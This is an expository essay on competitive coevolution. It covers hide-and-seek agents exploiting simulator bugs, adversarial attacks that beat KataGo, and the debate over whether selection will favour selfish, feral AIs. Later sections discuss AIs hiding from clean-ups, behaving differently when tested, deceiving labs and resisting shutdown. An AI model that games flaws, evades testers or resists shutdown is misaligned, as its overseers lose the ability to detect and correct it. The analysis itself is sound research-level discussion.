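The designer is still responsible when the test traces an unwanted trait's advantage to the population. Subtracting more than 1 from the Hawks' payoff, for example, would have made them less fit than Doves in every population. The designer also has to decide which traits are unwanted, since the test only shows where a trait gets its advantage and that decision can't be determined from the payoffs.

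## What experiments with fixed payoffs have produced

Scores in competitive coevolution depend on the current opponents, so a graph of fitness over time can stay flat while both sides get much better, or rise because the opponents got worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call such graphs effectively meaningless. Researchers need another way to measure the players to find out what a fixed payoff rule has produced.

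### Checking players against the past

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to tell steady progress from cycling in 1995, when they were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run ends, the computer plays the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from that generation and from every earlier one, then shades a grid according to the results. If progress is steady, players beat opponents from the distant past by wider margins than they beat recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly. If the populations are cycling, the grid has diagonal stripes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population that now plays paper would beat opponents from the period when they played rock and lose to those from the period when they played scissors.

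Cartlidge and Bullock tested the method on rock, paper, scissors. They evolved two populations of 20 players for 256 generations, and each player had three numbers that set its chances of choosing rock, paper or scissors. The populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the grid showed the expected stripes after the researchers blurred out small details. But none of the 22 grids they found in the literature had regular stripes. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. They showed that irregular cycling and random drift can both produce a tartan, so researchers can't tell from the grid alone whether selection is going in circles or having no effect.

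Even a smooth grid covers only opponents from the same run. Simione and Nolfi (2019) therefore distinguish local progress against current opponents from historical progress against earlier opponents and global progress against new ones. They wrote that previous experiments had not shown long-term global progress. The most common result was a cycle in which populations abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies. This favours the view that the population, rather than the designer, is in control, because selection kept returning to strategies it had already eliminated even though the payoffs never changed. Larger experiments have had more varied results.

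### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known of these experiments, a game of hide-and-seek from the AI company OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that they could push and lock. At each step, the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. An agent that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. The rule did not reward agents for touching boxes or ramps. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

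Baker and colleagues trained the agents through self-play with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Because they did not breed the agents, the results about shares of types under the replicator equation don't apply directly. The experiment still bears on the dispute, because the payoffs stayed fixed and each adjustment depended on scores against opponents that earlier adjustments had produced.

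The agents went through six stages:

| Games played | New strategy | Why it paid |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run | The basic rule rewards it |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | Seekers had learned to chase |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | Hiders were inside shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | Seekers were using ramps |
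| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | Ramps were locked far away, but some boxes were not |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building | Seekers were riding boxes |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Quanta Magazine reported that they had predicted chasing and shelters but not riding boxes, which they called box surfing. OpenAI's own account, *Emergent tool use*, mentions strategies that "we did not know our environment supported".

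Box surfing worked because the simulator let agents move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore push itself and the box along together. Baker and colleagues list this among the inaccuracies that their agents exploited. Packt Hub reports other exploits, in which hiders used faulty contact physics to remove ramps from the arena and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Without the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and kept running.

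These faults differ from the arms race because a fault in the physics exists from the first game, whoever is playing, although exploiting it may help only against certain opponents. Launching over a wall gains little if nobody is hiding behind it. Running away forever would probably help against almost any seeker, so by the frozen-opponent test the designers were right to deal with it by changing the payoffs. The evidence that the population influences which behaviours succeed comes mainly from the first four stages, which did not depend on a fault. Moving a ramp did not help a seeker until hiders built shelters, and the hiders built them because of what the seekers had learned.

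Baker and colleagues' results also give some support to the idea of designer control. The stages appeared in all three runs they plotted, and again when each agent had its own network. When they varied the arena less between games, fewer stages appeared. So the sequence was a fairly repeatable product of the game they had built, even though they hadn't foreseen it. They also thought that this arena would probably not produce more than six stages.

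Scores did not reliably reflect these changes. The hiders' average score continued to fall after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues also tested the agents by retraining them on five new tasks. On three tasks, the agents did slightly better than both untrained networks and networks trained only to explore. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than untrained networks and ended up no better, even though they had built shelters in millions of games.

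### Go programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs

Go has an obvious goal, and nobody suspects its rules of rewarding the wrong thing. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mostly by playing itself. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat it. Trained using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97 percent of games against it at settings where KataGo plays better than any human.

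The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but most amateurs can beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle. Training rewarded both programs for winning at Go. KataGo became superhuman by learning to beat versions of itself, while the adversary trained against one frozen opponent and learned little beyond how to beat it.

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped only partly. When it examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72 percent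 of 50 games.

An opponent that exploited the ring would have exposed this weakness in KataGo's scores, since losing a large group usually loses the game. But KataGo mainly played copies and earlier versions of itself, which did not play that way, so the payoff rule almost never penalized the flaw. This is strong evidence for the population's side on the limited point that a correct payoff rule removes only the weaknesses that an opponent in the run exploits.

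KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost always lost. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues retrained the adversary and beat the improved versions. It won 56 percent of games against a KataGo network from May 2024 that examined 65,536 positions per move. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the reply it needs.

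Tseng and colleagues then set up an arms race with nine rounds. In each round, a defender learned to resist the latest attacker, and a new attacker learned to beat that defender. When it searched far enough ahead, each defender soon beat the previous round's attacker in more than 95 percent of games. Defenders generally beat all earlier attackers, and attackers beat all earlier defenders. By Cliff and Miller's method, this would look like excellent progress on both sides. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the last defender, starting from an early version of the original adversary. With less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, the new attacker won 81 percent of games against the defender searching at a superhuman level.

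In Simione and Nolfi's terms, the defenders made historical progress but not enough global progress to be safe. The defence still helped, because attacks required more compute when the defender searched further. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type, and the ring attack still worked. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots and may never explore the positions that would expose them. They did not train an equally strong program without self-play to test this.

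### Digital Red Queen

A more recent experiment, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), again evolved programs, with a language model supplying the mutations. The programs competed in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors, and the computer places them in a shared memory of 8,000 cells and runs one instruction from each in turn. The aim is to be the last program running. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including each other's code, and a common tactic is to place a halting instruction where an opponent will run it.

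The payoff rule divides a fixed amount of credit among the survivors. In a battle with *N* warriors that lasts *T* steps, there are *N* points in total, and the warriors still alive at each step share *N*/*T* of them equally. The fitness of warrior *i* is

*fᵢ* = Σₜ (*N*/*T*) · *Aᵢ*(*t*) / Σⱼ *Aⱼ*(*t*)

where *Aᵢ*(*t*) is 1 if the warrior is alive at step *t* and 0 if it is not. With two warriors and 80,000 steps, both score 1 if they both survive. If one crashes after 20,000 steps, it scores 0.25 and the survivor scores 1.75. If it crashes after 60,000, the scores are 0.75 and 1.25, so the rule rewards early kills. With three warriors, if one crashes halfway through and the other two survive, each survivor scores 1.25, whichever of them caused the crash.

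A run begins with one warrior and proceeds in rounds:

1. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors or rewrites existing ones.
2. The computer scores each warrior in battles against the champions of earlier rounds.
3. It sorts the warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps only the best warrior in each cell of the grid. This preserves different kinds of warrior that would otherwise lose out to the current leader.
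4. The best warrior of the round becomes a champion. It never changes again, and later warriors have to fight it.

The opponents change only between rounds. Kumar and colleagues describe the method as deliberately minimal and suggest that future versions could let many warriors adapt to each other at the same time.

For comparison, they first evolved warriors in 294 separate runs, each against a different human-written opponent. Of the human warriors, 96 percent lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But each run had produced a specialist, and the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 28 percent of the human warriors.

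Kumar and colleagues then made 96 independent runs of many rounds, each run starting from a different human-written warrior. They tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that they treat as unseen, and they define a champion's generality as the fraction of these that it beats or draws with. Average generality rose over the rounds, and one of the best champions beat 80 percent of the human-written warriors and drew with another 4 percent. This is global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense, at least against human-written opponents.

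Part of the gain may have come from longer searching, since each run against a single opponent lasted the equivalent of only one round. But both experiments used the same payoff formula, which produced narrow specialists against one fixed opponent and more general warriors against a changing series of opponents. Generality rose even when each new warrior fought only the latest champion. In those runs, earlier champions could still serve as parents for new warriors, so the language model did not have to rediscover their code.

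#### Did the runs converge?

Runs that start from different warriors should end up with similar ones if the designer's fixed rules determine what counts as fit, but they could easily diverge if each population's history determines it. To compare the 96 runs, Kumar and colleagues represented each warrior's behaviour as its scores against all the human warriors, and its code as a list of numbers that captures the content of the text.

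Over the rounds, champions from different runs came to behave more alike, as measured by their lists of scores, while their source code stayed about as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues had largely not expected this and compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run, but that is partly a result of the method, because one new champion makes less difference when a warrior already has nine others to fight.

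The convergence that Kumar and colleagues found supports the view that fixed payoff rules keep competitive coevolution under designer control, but the effect is weak. It does not appear in every run and is visible only in statistics across many runs. If the trend they fitted holds, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Improvement alone could also produce some convergence. If two warriors each beat half of the human programs, and their successes are unrelated, they will have different results against 50 percent of the programs. If each beats 80 percent and their successes are still unrelated, they will differ on only 32 percent, because there are fewer defeats to differ on. Those who argue that fixed payoffs keep the designer in control can still count this as a success, since the runs improved by the same outside standard, but it is less impressive than finding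 a single best way to fight.

The runs shared a payoff rule, but they also used the same language model to write the warriors, the same instructions, and the same grid for selecting which warriors to keep. Any of these could have made the runs converge. The varied source code is some evidence that the model was not just writing the same program every time. Kumar and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a different payoff rule or language model, so the convergence supports the claim that all the designer's choices together shape the result, but it is little evidence of how much the payoffs contribute.

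Some features also seem to help Core War warriors against a wide range of opponents. In the archives from these runs, warriors that started many parallel processes did best on average, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop every process to kill the warrior. Kumar and colleagues warn that this average is only a rough guide, since the scores came from battles with different opponents. If the pattern is right, a substantial part of a warrior's success doesn't depend on which opponent it meets, though Core War also has cycles.

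Kumar and colleagues found cycles in which three champions beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. The number of cycles fell by 77 percent when each new warrior had to face up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so the longer list of opponents reduced cycling, as a hall of fame is meant to do. Without the grid used to keep variety, the search found worse warriors in each round, especially in the later ones.

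The designers could also predict the results to a limited extent. A simple statistical model that used only the numbers representing a warrior's source code explained about 46 percent of the variation in generality, which is respectable given that a small change to the code can reverse the outcome of a battle. But the researchers did not foresee everything the simulator allowed. As in hide-and-seek, they had to modify it, here because programs from the language model exploited edge cases such as numbers that grew astronomically large.

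### Language models that play against themselves

In Core War the language model wrote the players but did not learn from the battles. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models directly by self-play on three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a simple negotiation over resources. The model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. It was rewarded only when the game ended, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The researchers hoped that winning would require habits of reasoning that are also useful elsewhere, so they tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not used in training.

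The contrast between scores and progress is unusually clear here. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, a small version of Google's Gemini model:

| Training step | Win rate against the fixed Gemini opponent | Self-play win rate against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| **16** | 0% | 52.3% |
| **128** | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| **384** | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The self-play model improved more on the outside questions than the model with the fixed opponent, although only the latter seemed to be learning when judged by win rates alone. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the model with the fixed opponent found weaknesses to exploit and then levelled off, as Wang's adversary did on a larger scale.

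Self-play on all three games raised the average score of a model with four billion parameters on the outside questions from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Training it to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the score to only 39.7 percent. The gains varied widely between models. One with eight billion parameters improved by 10.1 points, but a Llama model already trained to follow instructions improved by 2.0, and a model already trained in reasoning by 1.4.

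The models' mathematics answers improved although the payoff rule contained no mathematics, so the designers, like Hillis with his parasites, got something they wanted without specifying it in the payoffs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned general habits from the games, such as working through a problem case by case. Another language model, acting as judge, found this habit in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics answers late in training. These figures are consistent with the explanation, but they don't show that the habit came from the games or that it caused the better answers.

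The results on other games are more mixed. The model trained on all three games won an average of 59.5 percent of its matches against a larger Gemini model, across those games and three new ones. The untrained model won 18.7 percent. But an instruction-tuned model without the self-play training won 57.6 percent, and it did considerably better at negotiation than the self-play model.

Liu and colleagues also trained separate specialists on single games and tested them on Pig Dice, a dice game none of them had practised. Against the Gemini model, the negotiation specialist won 98.6 percent of the time, almost the same as the poker specialist's 98.8 percent. When the specialists played each other, the poker specialist won 91.7 percent of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1 percent. The result of an outside test therefore depends on the opponent, and a weak opponent can hide a very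 large difference between specialists.

Fixed payoffs were also not enough to keep the training stable. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so some of its wins reflect its position more than its skill. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracted it from each new result before adjusting the model. If the first player averages 0.4, a win in that role counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. With the same games and payoffs but without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average on the outside questions fell from 44 to 40 percent. With the correction, the responses stayed above 1,000 characters and the average rose from 40 to 47 percent.

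## The Darwinian argument about AI markets and the domestication reply

In each of the experiments described so far, one team chose the payoffs and owned the computers. Nobody has that position in the market for AI products. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition there could produce AI agents that nobody intended. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

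1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between states weakens people's ability to select for safety.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the exceptions in nature will not protect people from AIs.
4. So the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish.

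He regards this outcome as likely, though he thinks that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

### What Lewontin's conditions establish

The first premise uses Richard Lewontin's three conditions, which Cartlidge's phrase-matching program also met. AIs vary because companies adapt them to different tasks. They resemble their predecessors because developers reuse code, data and designs. They differ in fitness because customers adopt some more than others and competitors imitate the successful ones. Inexact copying is enough for Hendrycks. In his sense, Chrome was a fitter browser than Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's newer browser uses the same technology as Chrome.

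This premise is easy to accept because the conditions can hold whichever traits are spreading. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, gives the direction of change. When offspring are exact copies, the average of a trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with fitness, so the average rises if individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter.

In the running Hawk-Dove table, let the trait be 1 for a Hawk and 0 for a Dove, so that its average is the share of Hawks, *x*. Then

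d*x*/d*t* = Cov(trait, fitness) = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*)

The rate is 0.072 with 10 percent Hawks and −0.072 with 90 percent. Both populations meet Lewontin's conditions, but selection favours fighting in the first and giving way in the second. The first premise therefore shows that selection will act on AIs, but not what it will favour.

### Why competition might weaken human choice

Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The second group of agents has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies may give their agents the same instruction. Hendrycks expects something similar to happen to supervision. If an agent works for months without needing correction, a company that stops checking its work saves money, and its rivals have to do the same.

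Hendrycks sees a trend of this kind in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and later language models acquired abilities their developers had not anticipated. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition eliminates safer products, because he doesn't describe an equally capable but more transparent system that lost out.

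People still decide which AIs to build and buy, which could be called artificial selection. Hendrycks deliberately avoids distinguishing this from natural selection. He argues that when people choose an AI to stay competitive, competitive pressure drives their choice, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, intentionally or not, often at the expense of others. By this definition, a cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest and an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless are both selfish. An AI that helps similar AIs but not people is also selfish, because those AIs carry much of the same information.

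This definition is so broad that the conclusion is less alarming than the word "selfish" suggests. A translation program that puts translators out of work is selfish even if it does exactly what its buyers wanted. Hendrycks himself points out that selfish agents need not seek power or preserve themselves, since either can reduce fitness. To show that selfish AIs would be dangerous, he needs reasons to think that traits such as deception and resistance to shutdown would help AIs spread.

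His shutdown example compares an AI that is simple to deactivate with one so entangled in a company's daily work that removing it is difficult. The entangled one will tend to last longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies install 200 copies of the simple AI and 100 of the entangled one every year. They remove half the simple copies each year but only a tenth of the entangled ones. The totals settle at 400 simple copies and 1,000 entangled ones. The entangled AI becomes two and a half times as common even though buyers choose the simple one twice as often.

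Selection can also produce cooperation, so Hendrycks considers whether it might do so between AIs and people. Reciprocity works while both sides have something to offer, and he expects people to have little to offer far more capable AIs. Kin selection favours helping relatives, but AIs are much more closely related to each other than to people. Group selection favours groups whose members help each other, but all-AI groups might outcompete mixed ones. These points mostly concern AIs that can manage without people. Until AIs can do that, being useful to people is one of the surest ways for them to spread.

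### The reply from dog breeding

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions but object that domestic dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet people have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient.

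Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. If the term includes selection by human choice, AIs certainly undergo it, but dogs show that such selection needn't produce selfish animals. If it means only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, it does tend to produce selfishness, but meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't show that AIs undergo it.

Hendrycks could answer that a docile dog is selfish by his definition, because its docility gets its genes copied. Boudry and Friederich consider a similar description, in which the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. They call this description gratuitous, since the breeders' tastes already explain the ears. The answer would also weaken Hendrycks's argument considerably, because if an obedient dog is selfish, a selfish AI might be harmless.

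Charles Darwin had already distinguished several kinds of selection in *On the Origin of Species*. In methodical selection, a breeder works towards a goal, while in unconscious selection, people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. Darwin used these familiar cases to prepare readers for natural selection, in which nobody chooses.

Unconscious selection is the hard case for the domestication reply. Each company that keeps an AI because it would be difficult to remove is making a human choice. Together, these choices make entangled AIs common, although none of the companies wanted this. Human choices can therefore produce a trait that nobody intended, just as blind selection can.

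### Who controls reproduction

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich conclude that current AI systems are domesticated by the same standard, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for instance, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild and copying itself.

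They add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. Even when people control the copying, what spreads therefore depends on what they want and how well they can recognise it. The Go program KataGo had a weakness that let an amateur beat it, even though its developer controlled its training and rewarded it for winning.

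Competition can constrain people's choices without favouring harmful traits. A breeder who sells to families with small children may go out of business by breeding aggressive dogs, so competition pushes that breeder towards gentle ones. Hendrycks also needs the claim that customers and rivals will reward harmful traits in AIs.

An AI that understands how people select AIs might hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that this threatens to be circular, since an AI with a motive to hide selfishness must already be selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, they say, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without provoking an effective response from designers. The circularity is a good objection to using deception to explain where selfishness comes from, but a weaker one against the idea that a selfish trait could arise another way, such as by an accident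 of training, and then survive because tests failed to detect it.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI evolution differs from typical natural selection under a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI developers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from many sources, whereas organisms usually change in small steps and inherit from one or two parents. Borrowing is not especially reassuring, though. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes that other lineages have evolved.

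### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich use two industries to show that competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In nuclear energy, safety standards rose, although early critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would erode them. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents.

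These cases refute the claim that competition always erodes safety, but they don't show that it will make AI safer. Boudry and Friederich say the outcome depends on consumer preferences, regulation and liability. The nuclear case may also reflect strict regulation more than competition.

They discuss two differences between AI and these industries. The first is that nuclear regulators can concentrate on well understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in countless ways. Boudry and Friederich reply that this breadth will also lead people to test AIs against many different criteria, none of which need favour selfishness. The second is that engineers understand how a reactor works much better than how a large neural network does. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. But they also mention potato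 varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous, which shows how selecting for visible traits can let in a harmful one.

### AIs that go feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that blind selection could act on AIs if they copied themselves without human supervision and the copies varied. Boudry and Friederich call such AIs feral, like domesticated animals that have regained control of their own reproduction. After many generations of competition for computing power and money, these AIs might seek dominance and resist being switched off.

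Biology gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature, yet some have established themselves there anyway. An AI that depends on a company's data centre may likewise be poorly suited to running elsewhere, but that does not guarantee it would fail there.

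If AIs escaped human control, selection among them would not necessarily become blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AIs might plan their own successors according to explicit criteria. People would then have lost control of both the criteria and the copying, but Hendrycks's argument from blind selection wouldn't apply.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They wrote about evolvable AI, whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. The paper's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises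 from an open environment. The paper's examples of ecosystem scenarios include Tierra, the simulated world in which programs copied themselves.

The three researchers think AI is getting close to evolving without human control, whereas Hendrycks claims it already does. They also think domestication offers less protection than Boudry and Friederich suppose. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises one of their reasons. Farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control, such as the taste of milk, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help an AI escape control.

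In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them harder to control. This is a fair reply to the claim that any increase in ability reduces control. But a chess program only has to choose moves, so its record is weak evidence about whether people could control an AI that can write software and understand its supervisors.

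The second disagreement is about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose files are public. The three researchers argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, and that users may select for models that grab attention or evade filters even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that many independent breeders also shaped dogs and medieval crops. He thinks people with different preferences will push AIs in different directions, making it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

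That depends on how different the preferences are. If thousands of companies want to hold people's attention, their separate choices will favor the same traits. Having many breeders also changes what control means, because each copy of an open-weight model may be chosen by someone even though nobody has a veto over the whole population.

#### Control that selects for escape

The April paper also compares imperfect control with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose there are a million copies of a self-copying program, and one in a thousand has a trait that helps it hide. Each clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide:

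| | Ordinary copies | Copies that hide | Share that hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| **After one clean-up** | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| **After two clean-ups** | 100 | 250 | 71% |

The clean-ups strongly favour programs that hide, but they also reduce the population from a million to about 350. The programs become a lasting problem only if the survivors can multiply faster than people remove them.

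Boudry accepts that feral AIs would probably be very hard to eliminate completely. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. However, he and Friederich had earlier listed most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because they copy themselves without varying. Human authors supply most of the new versions. The history of computer viruses is therefore weak evidence about programs that evolve by themselves.

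#### Testing only outward behaviour

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a letter in July 2026, together with a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even a breeder scenario can go wrong, because people's evaluation of complex AIs will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning based on observable traits. Testers can watch what an AI does but can't determine everything it might do from its internal workings, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures.

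If an AI fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a tester who tries 1,000 random cases has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. The tester needs about 30,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. An AI that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass all 30,000.

Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that until recently breeders could judge only outward traits, and concedes that this carries some risk. Breeding shows that people can often get the traits they want without understanding the mechanism. It is less reassuring about rare failures, because one bad animal usually does limited damage, whereas a developer can release millions of copies of the same AI at once.

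The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or emerged from training, gives AIs leverage over people, which could help the AIs gain the ability to replicate. They also cite reports that existing AI systems can copy themselves. Although this ability did not result from evolution, they think it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario.

Boudry says language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing. A moth's deceptive wing markings help it leave offspring, but he says a deployed model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that AI labs retrain models that behave deceptively. If labs remove the deception they detect, success at deceiving the labs affects which traits survive.

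While the evidence is uncertain, Müller and colleagues want policy to follow the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, and cites deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. In a further letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) write that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in governance without measurable thresholds.

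### The Darwin Gödel Machine

By definition, people in a breeder scenario both set the fitness criteria and control the copying. These two conditions matter to different parts of the dispute. Hendrycks's main argument is about the criteria, since he accepts that people choose which AIs to copy but thinks competition dictates their choices. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control of copying, but they need a claim about the criteria to predict that AIs will be docile. The warning that AI developers select for cognitive ability is about the criteria, while the warning about self-replication is about copying.

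Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code. Its name refers to an older idea by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who imagined an AI that would change its code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change was an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls this requirement impractical. As the April paper describes the newer system, it works like this:

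1. It selects a coding agent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. It uses a language model to create a new version of that agent.
3. It tests the new version on benchmarks to see whether it works and does something interestingly new.

The process also improves the system's ability to write code, so an improvement can help produce later ones. The April paper describes this as a move closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people chose the benchmarks, which consist of bugs to fix and other programming problems. Success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring, and none of the agents reproduce in the wild.

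Boudry has the stronger argument about fitness. A benchmark score doesn't depend on how many other agents are good at the same problem, so it is closer to the score in Cartlidge's phrase-matching program than to a payoff in Hawk-Dove. The source of variation has changed, though. Reynolds wrote the operators that mutated his tag players, which stayed the same throughout a run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolution can improve the system that writes the next variants. That could make its results harder to predict, even though people still set the test and can stop the run.

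Separating the two conditions makes it easier to compare this system with the other cases:

| | What determines success | Who can stop the copying |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog breeding** | Breeders' preferences | Each breeder, for their own dogs |
| **Darwin Gödel Machine** | Mainly benchmarks that people chose | The people running it |
| **Open-weight models** | The preferences of many users | Nobody, once the files are public |
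| **Tierra** | Leaving copies | Ray, who ran the program |
| **Feral AIs** | Leaving copies | Possibly nobody |

*Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a newer system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluation evolves alongside the agent and gets harder as the agent improves. People still control the copying, but as with Hillis's sorting networks and their parasites, what counts as success at any moment depends partly on what earlier rounds have produced. Boudry could no longer say that people set the benchmarks directly, only that they wrote the rules for changing them. His other point, that the agents do not reproduce in the wild, would still hold as long as the system stayed in the laboratory.

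## Whether conclusions about coded games apply to markets

Three conclusions about the market for AI products might seem to follow from the experiments with fixed payoffs:

1. If one author with fixed payoffs can lose control of what evolves, markets must be worse, because they have many authors and shifting payoffs.
2. If fixed payoffs keep a designer in control, regulators who fix the rules of a market stay in control too.
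3. Payoffs hardly matter either way, because whoever controls the copying decides the outcome.

To test them, it helps to know who sets the payoffs in such a market and whether the winners can change them.

### Who writes the payoffs

In a market, an AI system's payoff is the money, further development and wider use that it earns. At least four groups influence this, and a successful developer has ways to influence each of them:

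| Author | What the author decides | How a successful developer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyers** | Which systems earn money and stay in use | Advertise, or make its system hard to remove |
| **Developers** | Which versions get more training and a release | Rewrite its own rules |
| **Benchmark makers** | Which systems look best in comparisons | Promote the tests on which it does well |
| **Legislators** | Which conduct leads to fines or bans | Lobby |

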